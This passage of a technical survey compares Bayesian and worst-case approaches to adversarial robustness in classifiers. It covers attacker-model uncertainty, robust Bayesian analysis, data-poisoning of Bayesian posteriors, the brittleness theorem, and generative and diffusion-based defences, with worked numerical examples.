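A test without the weights casts some doubt on Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the weights help by reducing the influence of extreme attacks. On CIFAR-100, removing the weights lowered one network's robustness to noise from 67.1% to 64.0%, but another network scored 59.8% either way. Because the weights are so close to equal and there is no measure of variation between training runs, the three-point drop could easily be chance. The method also uses 100 steps for each training attack, while the adversarial-training baselines use ten.

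Compared with PGD training, the method gained 3.6 percentage points against random noise on CIFAR-10 and lost 13.3 under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the larger network gained 8.1 points against noise and lost 6.8 under PGD. That trade-off could be good for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is bad for a spam filter or a malware detector because the attacker will look for an alteration that works.

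## What the defence loses when the attacker model is wrong

A defence built on a distribution of attacks works well if real attackers behave roughly as the distribution predicts. Suppose a defender has to choose between two classifiers and is 95% sure that attackers will use method A rather than method B. The table shows each classifier's error rates under attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Expected error | Worst case |
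|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 12% | 10.1% | 12% |

At the defender's estimate of 5% for the probability of attack B, classifier 1 has the lower expected error, but classifier 2 has the lower worst-case error. If b is the probability of attack B, the expected error rates in per cent are 2 + 38b for classifier 1 and 10 + 2b for classifier 2. They are equal at b = 8/36, or about 22%, so classifier 1 would still have the lower expected error if the true probability were 20%, four times the defender's estimate. However, classifier 1's error rate is only 8 percentage points lower than classifier 2's under attack A, and it is 28 points higher under attack B.

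### When the two risks coincide

Write R(f, p) for the expected risk of classifier f under attacker model p. An average can't exceed a maximum, so if p gives probability only to permitted alterations,

$$R(f,p)\;\le\;R_{\text{worst}}(f).$$

The two sides are equal only if the attacker model assigns all its probability to alterations that cause an error, for almost every clean input where such an alteration is permitted.

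One such alteration per input is enough. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes that a most damaging attack without any randomness always exists for a given classifier. Worst-case risk is therefore the highest expected risk that any permitted attacker model can produce:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_p R(f,p)$$

So a worst-case defender is like a Bayesian whose attacker model changes with every classifier under consideration.

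### Least favourable attacks

A single, fixed attacker model can also lead to the minimax classifier, the one with the lowest worst-case risk, but only if the model is the least favourable distribution. This is the model that leaves the defender with the highest risk even after the best response to it. In the example, the lower of the two expected error rates rises from 2% at b = 0 to 12% at b = 1. The least favourable belief is therefore certainty that B will come, and the best response to it, classifier 2, is the minimax classifier.

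This works whenever a classifier f* and an attacker model p* are best responses to each other, so that for every other f and p

$$R(f^*,p)\;\le\;R(f^*,p^*)\;\le\;R(f,p^*).$$

The left inequality means that R(f*, p*) is the worst-case risk of f*. The right one means that every other classifier has at least that much risk under p*, and therefore in its own worst case.

*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) finds such a pair for linear classifiers. Let w* be the weights with the lowest worst-case loss when the attacker may shift each feature by ε. The matching attack shifts every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss of w*, whatever classifier the defender uses. A defender who minimises the average loss on the shifted data gets w* again, provided none of its weights is zero. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) gives a more general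 result for two labels. Some optimal attack yields a probability for each label at every point, and choosing the more probable label gives the lowest possible worst-case risk.

This can fail when two classifiers tie. If classifier 2 instead erred on 30% of inputs under A and 12% under B, the least favourable belief would be 50:50, and both classifiers would have an expected error of 21%. A Bayesian with that belief would have no reason to prefer either, although classifier 1's worst case is 40% and classifier 2's is 30%. The defender can improve on both worst cases by choosing at random for each input, using classifier 1 with probability 9/28 and classifier 2 otherwise. This gives an error rate of 21% under either attack, as long as attackers can't predict the choice. *Randomization matters* (2020) proves that in a game where the attacker is penalised for altering inputs, no pair of non-random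 strategies is stable. The spam filter was unstable in the same way when the penalty for deletion was low, and had to keep reversing itself.

### Attackers who respond to the classifier

The defender's 5% could mean that 5% of attackers know only method B and the rest know only method A, in which case the mix of attacks stays the same whichever classifier the defender deploys. It could also mean that every attacker knows both methods and B has just been rare so far.

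Suppose B takes extra work, which attackers will do only if it raises their success rate by more than 5 percentage points. Against classifier 2 it adds only 2 points, so they use A. The defender's records accurately describe these attacks on classifier 2 and contain almost nothing but A, so the defender predicts an error rate of about 2% for classifier 1. But B adds 38 points against classifier 1, so once the defender deploys it, every attacker switches to B and the error rate rises to 40%.

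To allow for this, a defender can put probabilities on types of attacker instead of on attacks. If a share $p_t$ of attackers are of type t, and each type picks the most damaging attack from the set $\mathcal A_t$ that it can carry out, the expected risk is

$$\sum_t p_t\,\max_{a\in \mathcal A_t}R(f,a).$$

If there is only one attacker type and it can make any permitted alteration, this is the worst-case risk. Roussillon and Loiseau's equilibrium defence has the same structure.

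Arce and colleagues train classifiers against simulated attacks that respond to the classifier, but the method of attack stays fixed.

### Bounding the cost of a wrong model

How much a wrong model costs depends on how wrong it is. Let p be the defender's distribution over attacks and q the true one. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event S:

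$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sup_S|p(S)-q(S)|$$

If losses lie between 0 and 1, swapping p for q can't change any classifier's expected loss by more than this distance. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) recommends total variation for decision problems partly because it gives such simple bounds on expected utility. Let $f_p$ be the best classifier under p and $f_q$ the best under q. Then

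$$R(f_p,q)\le R(f_p,p)+\mathrm{TV}\le R(f_q,p)+\mathrm{TV}\le R(f_q,q)+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

Acting on the wrong model therefore raises the error rate by at most twice the distance. If B's true probability is 30% instead of 5%, the distance is 0.25 and the bound allows an increase of up to 50 percentage points. The actual increase is 2.8 points, since classifier 1 errs on 13.4% of inputs and classifier 2 on 10.6%.

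The bound is useful when q is close to p. For a noisy sensor, a large sample of past readings can keep the two close. But an attacker chooses q and has no reason to choose one near the defender's guess. If everyone switches to B, the distance is 0.95 and the bound is 190 percentage points, which is too large to limit the loss.

Even an excellent forecast can be far from the attacker's actual behaviour by this measure. Suppose the attacker always makes exactly the alteration the defender predicts, but the defender has added a little Gaussian noise to the forecast to allow for uncertainty. For any given clean input, the distance is 1, the maximum, because a Gaussian gives zero probability to any single point. The bound is then useless, although the defence may still work well.

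The defender picks $f_p$ to do well on the attacks that $p$ makes likely, so the classifier's remaining errors tend to involve attacks that $p$ makes unlikely. A method such as PGD searches for errors without using $p$, so it may still find them.

### Robust Bayesian analysis

A defender who doesn't trust a single distribution can use a set of them. *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* (Wallstrom and Higdon, 2013) describes robust Bayesian inference as examining how conclusions vary across sets of plausible priors and models. If the smallest and largest answers are close, the conclusion is robust.

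A common choice of set keeps a share 1 − k of the original belief and lets the remaining share k be anything at all. Statisticians call this contamination. The highest expected error a classifier can have over the set is

$$(1-k)\times\text{expected error}+k\times\text{worst-case error}.$$

For the two classifiers in the example, this gives

$$3.9+36.1k\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10.1+1.9k,$$

which are equal at k = 6.2/34.2, or about 18%. This is really the same switching point as before. If the free 18% all goes to B, the total probability of B is 0.82 × 0.05 + 0.18, or 22%. Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary Bayesian choice and k = 1 gives the minimax choice. No dataset reveals the right k, but the defender only has to judge whether more or less than 18% of the belief could be arbitrarily wrong.

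*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) instead defines the set as all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence C of the original. The worst distribution in this set weights the original probabilities by exp(λ × loss), with λ depending on C. Probabilistic adversarial training uses the same weighting in $R_\lambda$. In the example, the choice switches at C ≈ 0.18. The method has a serious weakness for security because it can only reweight attacks that the original model contains. An attack with probability zero keeps probability zero however large C is, whereas contamination can include attacks nobody thought of.

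*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) points out that a large dataset produces a very concentrated posterior, so the set of distributions within a fixed divergence of it is tiny. The decision hardly varies across that set, so it looks robust even if the model is badly wrong. A defender with millions of records of old attacks faces this problem.

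The switching point can also serve as a score for individual predictions. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) contaminated the probabilities that a naive Bayes classifier had learned and increased k until the predicted label changed. A prediction that changes only at a larger k counts as more reliable. They rejected the least reliable predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the remainder over all rejection rates. They compared this with ranking by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the label probabilities are.

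Neither the robustness score nor entropy was consistently better. On one set of solar-flare records, the robustness score averaged 89% and entropy 86%. On a set of heart scans, a version of the score that contaminates the whole joint distribution reached 57%, against 95% for entropy. Combining the two rankings was usually best or a close second. Detavernier and De Bock distinguish their score from adversarial robustness and did not test it on attacked inputs.

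The score for the whole joint distribution has a simple formula when there are two labels. Let Δ be the difference between the joint probabilities of the input with the predicted label and with the other label. The worst contamination puts the whole share k on this particular input with the other label, so the prediction changes at

$$k=\frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}.$$

With dozens of features, any particular input is extremely improbable, so Δ and k are both tiny. They can still be used to rank predictions, but a small k doesn't show that the classifier is likely to be wrong.

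### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that worst-case rules throw away real information. If the defender is right to be 95% sure of A, choosing classifier 2 means about 101 errors per 1,000 attacked inputs instead of 39. *Insider threat modeling* lists conservatism and the assumption of common knowledge among the known limitations of game-theoretic solutions. A defence can also depend on knowledge of the attacker to work at all. In the malware experiment, averaging over possible originals gained nothing without that knowledge.

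PGD training also increases errors on clean images, and roughly tripled them in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues. The ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers alter more than about a fifth of the images, so below that level it is the better choice if all errors are equally bad. This argument is strong for a photo-sorting app but weaker for a malware detector, where a missed attack may do far more harm than a false alarm and the attacker decides how many attacks to send.

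Worst-case rules also depend on assumptions, since someone has to choose the permitted set of perturbations. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) prove that the guaranteed utility of a decision can only fall as the perturbation radius grows. A defender who sets the radius too low will therefore think the decision is safer than it is.

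Harikumar and colleagues combine the two approaches. They consider choices such as which treatment to give a patient when some variable, for example a cholesterol reading, may shift by up to ε. The value of a decision d is its utility U under the worst shift:

$$V_d=\min_{\lVert \xi'-\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}U_d(\xi')$$

The utility function is uncertain, so the method uses a posterior distribution to calculate the probability that each decision has the highest $V_d$. It then gathers the data expected to most reduce uncertainty about which decision that is. In a simulation with three possible decisions and a radius of 0.3, this gave better average and worst-case outcomes under perturbation than five other ways of choosing data. A security defender could similarly use probabilities for things that don't react, such as the mix of legitimate mail, and assume the worst about things an attacker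 controls.

The spam tests by Naveiro and colleagues give the Bayesian approach some support, because their filter coped well with errors in its assumptions about the spammer's beliefs. But those errors were random. A spammer who chose the most damaging departure from the model would be a harder test, and much closer to the worst-case standard.

### Poisoned training records

The failures discussed so far come from a wrong attacker model. The evasion defences also assume that the training data from which they learn about clean inputs and labels is untouched. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows that a little tampering can be enough to move a posterior. The victim is an "oblivious" Bayesian, who doesn't consider that anyone might have altered the data. The attacker knows the model and the data but can only delete or copy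 genuine records.

If record $X_i$ ends up appearing $w_i$ times, the posterior becomes

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid X)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_i p(X_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}.$$

The attacker chooses a target posterior $\pi_A$ and looks for the counts that bring $\pi_w$ closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence, using at most B deletions and copies. The gradient of the divergence shows which records to change:

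$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_w)}{\partial w_i}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_w}\big[\log p(X_i\mid\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_A}\big[\log p(X_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

The attacker gains by copying records that fit the target posterior better, on average, than the current posterior, and by deleting records that fit it worse. The attacker can estimate both averages from samples, so they don't need a formula for either posterior. One version of the attack changes a single record at a time and recalculates the gradient after each change.

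In the original data from a real microcredit trial involving 16,560 Mexican businesses, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% credible interval that included zero. After an attack deleted or copied 20 data points, 0.12% of the total, the estimate rose to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker using the altered data would conclude that microcredit raises profits. The attack also visibly changed the estimated noise level, so it was less targeted than it might have been.

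Outliers account for much of this. The model assumes normally distributed profits, which gives extreme values enormous influence, and removing just one business from the data shifts the estimate a good deal. In simulations by Carreau and colleagues, the same number of changes had little effect on low-noise data and a large effect on noisy data. A model with heavier tails would probably have been harder to manipulate.

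Carreau and colleagues also attacked a spam filter trained on 979 text messages. The filter originally treated the word "your" as evidence of spam, with only a 0.6% probability that its coefficient was negative. After 25 changes to the training data, that probability exceeded 90%, so the filter treated the word as a sign of legitimate mail. For "send", 10 changes were enough. The attacks mostly deleted spam containing the word and copied some legitimate messages that had it. The researchers measured the effect on the coefficients but not on how much spam would get through. A spammer could produce copies by sending the same message repeatedly, but would need access to the database to delete anything.

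Prior knowledge gives some protection. In a model of house prices, 30 changes to a dataset of 404 records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from about 3.2 to 0.7 under a weak prior. With a prior tightly centred on 3.0, the estimate fell only to about 1.4. But that prior was close to the clean estimate, and a tight prior centred on a wrong value would resist correct data just as strongly. Removing duplicate records isn't a full defence either, because datasets often contain genuine duplicates and the attack also works with deletions alone.

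An attacker can target the defender's uncertainty too. In a simulation with 100 records, 25 changes doubled the posterior standard deviation of a slope. If a defence chooses by expected utility, the attacker may therefore be able to change its decisions without changing its best guess.

### The brittleness theorem

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, study small changes to the model rather than to the data. They consider a Bayesian model of continuous data in which each distribution can move by at most α in total variation, and an observer who records each data point to within δ. Under a weak condition that most standard models satisfy, they prove that for any α > 0, once δ is small enough, such changes can bring the posterior estimate of a quantity arbitrarily close to any value the prior allowed. This holds for any number of data points, whatever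 their values.

Wallstrom and Higdon explain the mechanism with a small example. A parameter θ between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior, sets the mean of a bell-like distribution. The data 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40 give a posterior mean of 0.26. Wallstrom and Higdon then change every distribution with θ below 0.99 by cutting a notch around each data point, where the density becomes zero. The notches can be so narrow that the distributions barely change in total variation, but the data are now impossible unless θ is at least 0.99. The posterior mean jumps to almost 1, although the chance of four such low values at θ = 0.99 is only about $10^{-38}$.

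Some critics accept the brittleness theorem but deny that it matters for Bayesian practice, because nobody would know where to put the notches before seeing the data or believe in them afterwards. Evans, in a review for *Mathematical Reviews*, adds that real measurements always have a finite number of possible values, and that brittleness tells us little if the set of priors is too large. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, disagreed, writing that such challenges to Bayesian inference "remain unanswered".

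Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would rule out the whole method. They also show that the models needn't make the data nearly impossible. In one example, the models may differ from a reference distribution by at most a factor γ in the probability of each data point. The upper bound on the posterior estimate of a certain probability then approaches

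$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma^{-2n}}$$

after n very precise observations. With γ = 1.1, the bound is 0.5 before any data, 0.87 after ten observations and above 0.999 after fifty. Each model is only slightly off at each point, but the small errors multiply. They draw the conclusion that learning and robustness conflict, because data can only change a belief if the models disagree about how probable the data are.

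*Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference* (2014) finds a related instability that arises even when the prior is not tailored to the observed data. If a prior rules out the true distribution, the posterior can never converge to it. Mixing in a tiny amount of probability concentrated around the true distribution can make the posterior converge, so two almost identical priors may lead to different conclusions no matter how much data is collected.

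Owhadi and Scovel (2015) explain in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that inference is robust when the priors vary in only finitely many ways, but brittle when the defender fixes finitely many features and leaves everything else free. An adversarial risk analysis that varies a spammer's costs, gains and beliefs is robust in this sense, but only because it excludes every spammer who doesn't fit its template. Allowing for any attacker within a small distance of the template makes it brittle. A finite number of possible messages helps less than it seems to, because with 54 yes/no features each message is so improbable that a tiny contamination can reverse its label.

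The theorem alters the defender's own model, which an attacker usually can't touch, so it doesn't describe an attack. The critics' best argument is that a distribution tuned to the exact position of the data would be an absurd coincidence in nature. That argument is still weaker in security, because an attacker who has seen the classifier or its training records can do the tuning on purpose. Carreau and colleagues' attack does this with the training records.

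## Classifying with a probabilistic model of clean data

Because an attacker model can be wrong, some defences model only what clean inputs look like. A generative classifier learns this separately for each label and picks the label under which the input is most plausible. Purification moves the input towards likely data before an ordinary classifier labels it. Designers of both methods hope that a small alteration can't make an input look like a genuine example of another label.

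### Analysis by synthesis

Bayes' theorem turns a generative classifier's distributions p(x|y) into label probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x')=\frac{p(x'\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c}p(x'\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

Naive Bayes spam filters work this way, but they treat features as independent, which is too crude for images. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built a richer version called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It has one variational autoencoder for each digit. The autoencoder for digit y includes a network $G_y$ that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of that digit.

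To classify an image, ABS searches each digit's network for the z that best reproduces it. The search tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score for digit y is then

$$\ell_y(x')=\max_z\Big\{-\frac{\lVert G_y(z)-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}-\text{penalty}(z)\Big\}+\text{const.}$$

where the penalty is larger for less probable values of z. The digit with the highest score wins. If no digit fits well, a small constant in the final formula pulls the probabilities towards 10% each, so the model does not give confident labels to images of random noise.

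The scores change only gradually as the image changes. Suppose the closest image that the correct digit's network can produce is at distance $d_y$ from the clean input, and the closest that any other network can produce is at distance $d_c$. An alteration of size ε can raise the first distance by at most ε and lower the second by at most ε. Ignoring the penalties, the verdict therefore can't change if

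$$\varepsilon<\frac{d_c-d_y}{2}.$$

With the penalties included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe radius of 0.69 in Euclidean distance. This radius is proven only if the search finds the closest possible image every time. They think the search comes very close to doing so, but gradient search doesn't guarantee it.

They also ran many attacks on each model and kept the most damaging result for each digit. The table shows the accuracy that remained. "Rounded" models turn every pixel black or white before classifying.

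| Model | Clean | Euclidean, 1.5 | Max norm, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| PGD-trained network | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Mądry and colleagues trained the PGD network against max-norm attacks, and it resists those well but gives little protection against other kinds. ABS has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its failure under the max norm isn't surprising, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, and the attacks typically needed only 2.3 to fool ABS. Rounding raises ABS to 77%, but it also raises an ordinary network to 64%, so much of that protection comes from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels rather than from Bayes' theorem.

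The 80% is an upper limit on the true figure. The search inside ABS blocks the usual gradient calculation, and Schott and colleagues concede that this may give their model an unfair advantage. To compensate, they used attacks that need no gradients and one designed for ABS, which pulls the image towards the best reconstruction of a wrong digit. The attack designed for ABS left 85% of digits correctly classified at radius 1.5, while two general-purpose attacks left 83%.

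ABS also had trouble beyond MNIST. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean photographs correctly. It also becomes impractical with many labels because it searches a separate network for each one.

### Diffusion purification

Purification lets the defender keep an accurate classifier and clean up its inputs. Unlike the prediction-time methods of Gallego and colleagues, it usually does not explicitly model the attacker. Schott and colleagues gave two reasons why early versions failed: many altered images already look like normal data, so the purifier has nothing to correct, and the classifier behind it is as easy to fool as before.

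Diffusion models revived the idea because they represent images much better than earlier generative models did. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses one like this:

1. Shrink the observed image slightly and add Gaussian noise η, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$.
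2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow steadily closer, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the noise increases. But too much noise erases what the image shows, so the defender has to choose an intermediate amount.

The theorem doesn't establish how close the two distributions are at that point. An alteration can be much smaller than the noise in every pixel and still be detectable across the whole image. If an attacker shifts each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the whole shift has a length of 0.2 × √3072, or about 11 standard deviations, so a network sensitive to that direction could still respond to it.

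In the first tests on CIFAR-10, with max-norm changes of up to 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy with a standard network, compared with 65.2% for the best network of the same type adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it kept 40.9% at a radius of 4/255, compared with 37.9%. DiffPure also worked against several kinds of attack. On CIFAR-10, it kept 70.9% at a Euclidean radius of 1, compared with 19.2% for a network trained on max-norm attacks.

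When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one in the same experiments, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, while clean accuracy rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. It could also mean that the randomness hindered this particular attack, in which case a better attack would remove much of the gain. The choice of attack did affect the results, since one that used approximate gradients left accuracy at 81.4%.

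In 2023, Lee and Kim noted that existing attacks had been designed for adversarially trained networks and might not be the most effective against purification. When they used PGD with gradients averaged over the defence's random choices, DiffPure's accuracy with the same type of network dropped to about 47%. This was well below the 65.2% for adversarial training and reversed the comparison that had made DiffPure look like the best defence. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) cites this work and a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as showing that the original evaluation overestimated the gain. It adds that researchers still didn't fully understand why diffusion models improve robustness, or how to evaluate them properly given their randomness.

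DiffPure still beats an undefended network, but it is slow, and Nie and colleagues themselves rule it out for real-time use.

### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier, which removes the second weakness that Schott and colleagues identified. The defender needs a model that takes a label as an extra input. It adds noise to the observed image and asks the model to predict the noise once for each label. The label that gives the smallest average error wins, because

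$$\log p(x'\mid y)\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\big[w_t\,\lVert\eta-\hat\eta(x'_t,t,y)\rVert^2\big]+\text{const.}$$

Here $x'_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $\hat\eta$ is the model's prediction of the noise, and $w_t$ is the weight on that level. The classifier uses the right-hand side in Bayes' theorem as if it were the log-probability. But the right-hand side is only a lower bound, and if it is looser for one label than for another, the classifier could choose the wrong label even without an attack.

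Chen and colleagues tested such a classifier in 2023, shifting each input slightly towards higher probability before classifying it. It kept 75.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks with a max-norm radius of 8/255, outperforming the adversarially trained networks they compared it with. DiffPure had also looked better than adversarial training until researchers tested it with stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues' classifier is a single model with usable gradients, so hidden weaknesses are less likely but still possible.

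In 2024 they followed with a version that uses randomised smoothing to provide certificates. On CIFAR-10 it certified more than 80% of images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. These radii are small compared with the distance of about 1.74 that an attacker can move an image by changing every value by 8/255. A radius of 0.5 covers max-norm changes of only about 2.3/255.

### Two intervals and a 5% floor

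Better generative models would presumably improve all these defences. But even perfect knowledge of the clean data doesn't give worst-case security.

Suppose a filter classifies each message by a single number. Legitimate messages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, spam between 1.1 and 2.1, and the two are equally common. Without an attacker, a filter that blocks everything above 1.05 never makes a mistake. Now suppose an attacker can change any message's number by up to 0.1.

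Take a legitimate message at x, somewhere between 0.9 and 1, and pair it with the spam message at x + 0.2. The attacker can move either of them to x + 0.1. Whatever label the filter f gives that point, it is wrong for one of the two. Adding up over all such pairs,

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)\;\ge\;\frac12\int_{0.9}^{1}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x+0.1)\neq\text{legitimate}\}+\mathbf{1}\{f(x+0.1)\neq\text{spam}\}\Big)\,dx=\frac12\times0.1=5\%.$$

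The bracket always equals 1, and the ½ is there because each category makes up half the messages. Choosing labels at random doesn't help, since the two error probabilities still add up to 1.

The threshold at 1.05 achieves a worst-case risk of exactly 5%. An attacker can push legitimate messages above 0.95 over it and pull spam below 1.15 under it, and each group makes up 2.5% of all messages. For a radius ε, the lowest possible worst-case risk is zero up to ε = 0.05 and then ε − 0.05, until the radius becomes comparable with the width of the intervals.

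Knowing something about the attacker can remove this floor. If only spammers alter messages, the defender can lower the threshold to 1.0. Spam can't get below that, and legitimate messages stay where they are, so the error rate is zero.

The example also shows a weakness of generative classifiers. Between 1.0 and 1.1 both categories have probability zero, so Bayes' theorem gives 0/0. A real model would give that region a tiny probability under each label, and its classification would depend on which was larger. Clean data can't show which should be larger, and the attacker will put messages in this region. The defender can at least tell that a message in the gap has been altered. A filter that is allowed not to classify a message could therefore reject it, but it would also reject some legitimate messages.

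### The ordinary and the adversarial Bayes classifier

A perfect generative classifier that picks the most probable label is an ordinary Bayes classifier, so it has the lowest possible error on clean inputs. It does not necessarily minimise worst-case risk at a given radius, as the adversarial Bayes classifier does.

In the two-interval example, any labelling of the gap is optimal on clean data. A filter could label 1.0 to 1.05 as spam and 1.05 to 1.1 as legitimate and still make no mistakes without an attacker. But every message within 0.1 of the gap would be open to attack, so the worst-case risk would be 10% instead of 5%. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the similar but more general point that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples if the data leave part of the domain empty, but not if they fill it. However, the book counts only alterations that leave the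 true label unchanged, while worst-case risk also counts those that move an input into the other category's region.

When the categories overlap, the two kinds of classifier can disagree about the data themselves. Suppose 90% of messages are legitimate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% are spam and lie between 0.50 and 0.52. Spam is much denser than legitimate mail in that strip, so the ordinary Bayes classifier blocks everything there.

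| Filter | Clean error | Worst-case risk, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| Blocks nothing | 10% | 10% |

The first filter does badly under attack because an attacker can move all the spam out of the strip and all the legitimate messages between 0.40 and 0.62 into it. No filter can have a worst-case risk below 10%, because an attacker who moves those legitimate messages into the strip makes them the majority there, and the defender's best response is then to let everything through. The first filter was built with perfect knowledge of the clean data, yet its worst-case risk is three times this minimum.

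Both arguments rely on a least favourable attack. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) sets out the general theorem that the lowest achievable worst-case risk equals the ordinary Bayes error after the attacker has moved each category's distribution by at most ε to make the two as hard to tell apart as possible. In the two-interval example, this attack makes the paired messages, which are 10% of the total, indistinguishable, so any filter gets half of them wrong.

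The example also shows a problem with adversarial training. Training minimises a smooth loss in place of the number of errors. Frank reports that no convex loss guarantees, for every data distribution, that driving the worst-case loss to its minimum also minimises the worst-case risk. For continuous data and the usual convex losses, this guarantee holds only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is essentially unique. It isn't in the two-interval example, because thresholds at 1.0 and 1.1 are both optimal while some labellings in between are not. A network trained with the logistic loss would approach a probability of 50% throughout the gap, where predicting slightly above or below 50% gives about the same loss. Training could therefore end with a worst-case risk of either 5% or 10%. Frank considers such cases rather atypical.

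*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that when several adversarial Bayes classifiers exist, they can differ in clean error, so choosing the one with the lowest clean error can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In many of the paper's examples, the adversarial classifier's boundary lies close to the ordinary Bayes classifier's. The narrow strip of spam is an exception, because the adversarial classifier has no boundary there.

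Even a tiny error in the model of clean data can change the answer a lot. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally common categories, each concentrated at a single point in the plane. The attacker can barely reach far enough to move all three to the same place, so the best possible worst-case risk is 2/3. If one point is even slightly farther away, the attacker can confuse only the other two, and the risk drops to 1/3. The jump comes from the sharp limit ε on how far the attacker can move a point. Kim and Kwon replace this limit with a cost that rises smoothly with distance. They prove that the optimal classifier for data estimated from a sample then approaches the one for the true distribution, at least along a subsequence of growing samples. For two categories with continuous data, the robust classifier is also usually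 unique.

Learning from finite data adds another conflict. Zhang and colleagues study how quickly the two kinds of error can shrink in nonparametric classification as the number n of training examples grows. For a range of radii, no method can reach the fastest rate for both. In one case, where the radius shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, the best achievable excess in worst-case risk shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$, but only like $n^{-1/3}$ for methods whose clean error falls as fast as possible. The conflict is mild, since the ratio of the slower rate to the faster one grows like $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 for a million examples if constants are ignored.

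### When the ordinary Bayes classifier is robust

The strip of spam is vulnerable because one category is narrow and the other is broad. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, show that this kind of asymmetry causes vulnerability more generally. Suppose that, along some direction, two categories follow bell curves with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. A short way from the centre, the narrow category's probability falls sharply while the other's hardly changes. The two are equal at a distance of about 0.03, so a shift of that size changes the classification of a typical member of the narrow category. Other features can move the boundary somewhat further out, but its distance from the centre still goes to zero as the narrow category's standard deviation does.

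The opposite holds if the categories are equally narrow. When two round bell curves have equal spread and their centres are much farther apart than that spread, nearly every input is safe against changes smaller than half the distance between the centres. This is true in any number of dimensions, which is evidence against the idea that high-dimensional inputs make adversarial examples unavoidable.

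Richardson and Weiss tested this on realistic images. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to photographs of faces and to MNIST digits, then sampled new images from the fitted models, so they knew the true distributions exactly. When the task was to tell male from female faces and the data were symmetric, attackers needed an average Euclidean change of 3.3 to fool the optimal classifier, which visibly altered the face. After they added one broad component to each category, a change of 0.9 was enough to fool the new optimal classifier, and the altered faces looked almost identical to the originals. Both classifiers used the true generative model, so a perfect model of the data doesn't guarantee a robust classifier.

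They then trained ordinary neural networks on all 15 symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate classifier was known to exist. Every network was accurate but easy to fool. For detecting smiles, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Training on up to a million images or using wider or deeper networks made no significant difference. A support vector machine is an older method that looks for a boundary far from the data. Fooling one with a suitable curved boundary on the same task took an average change of 2.23. On these datasets, the networks' weakness came from how they learned, not from the data.

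## Whether Bayesian neural networks resist attacks without special training

Ordinary training picks one of the many networks that fit the data, and the networks that Richardson and Weiss trained were fragile even where a robust classifier existed. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) averages over many networks that fit the data, which might make it harder to fool. The training data make these networks agree on ordinary inputs but not necessarily on strange ones, so an alteration that fools one network may fail on the others. The averaged prediction should then at least become uncertain.

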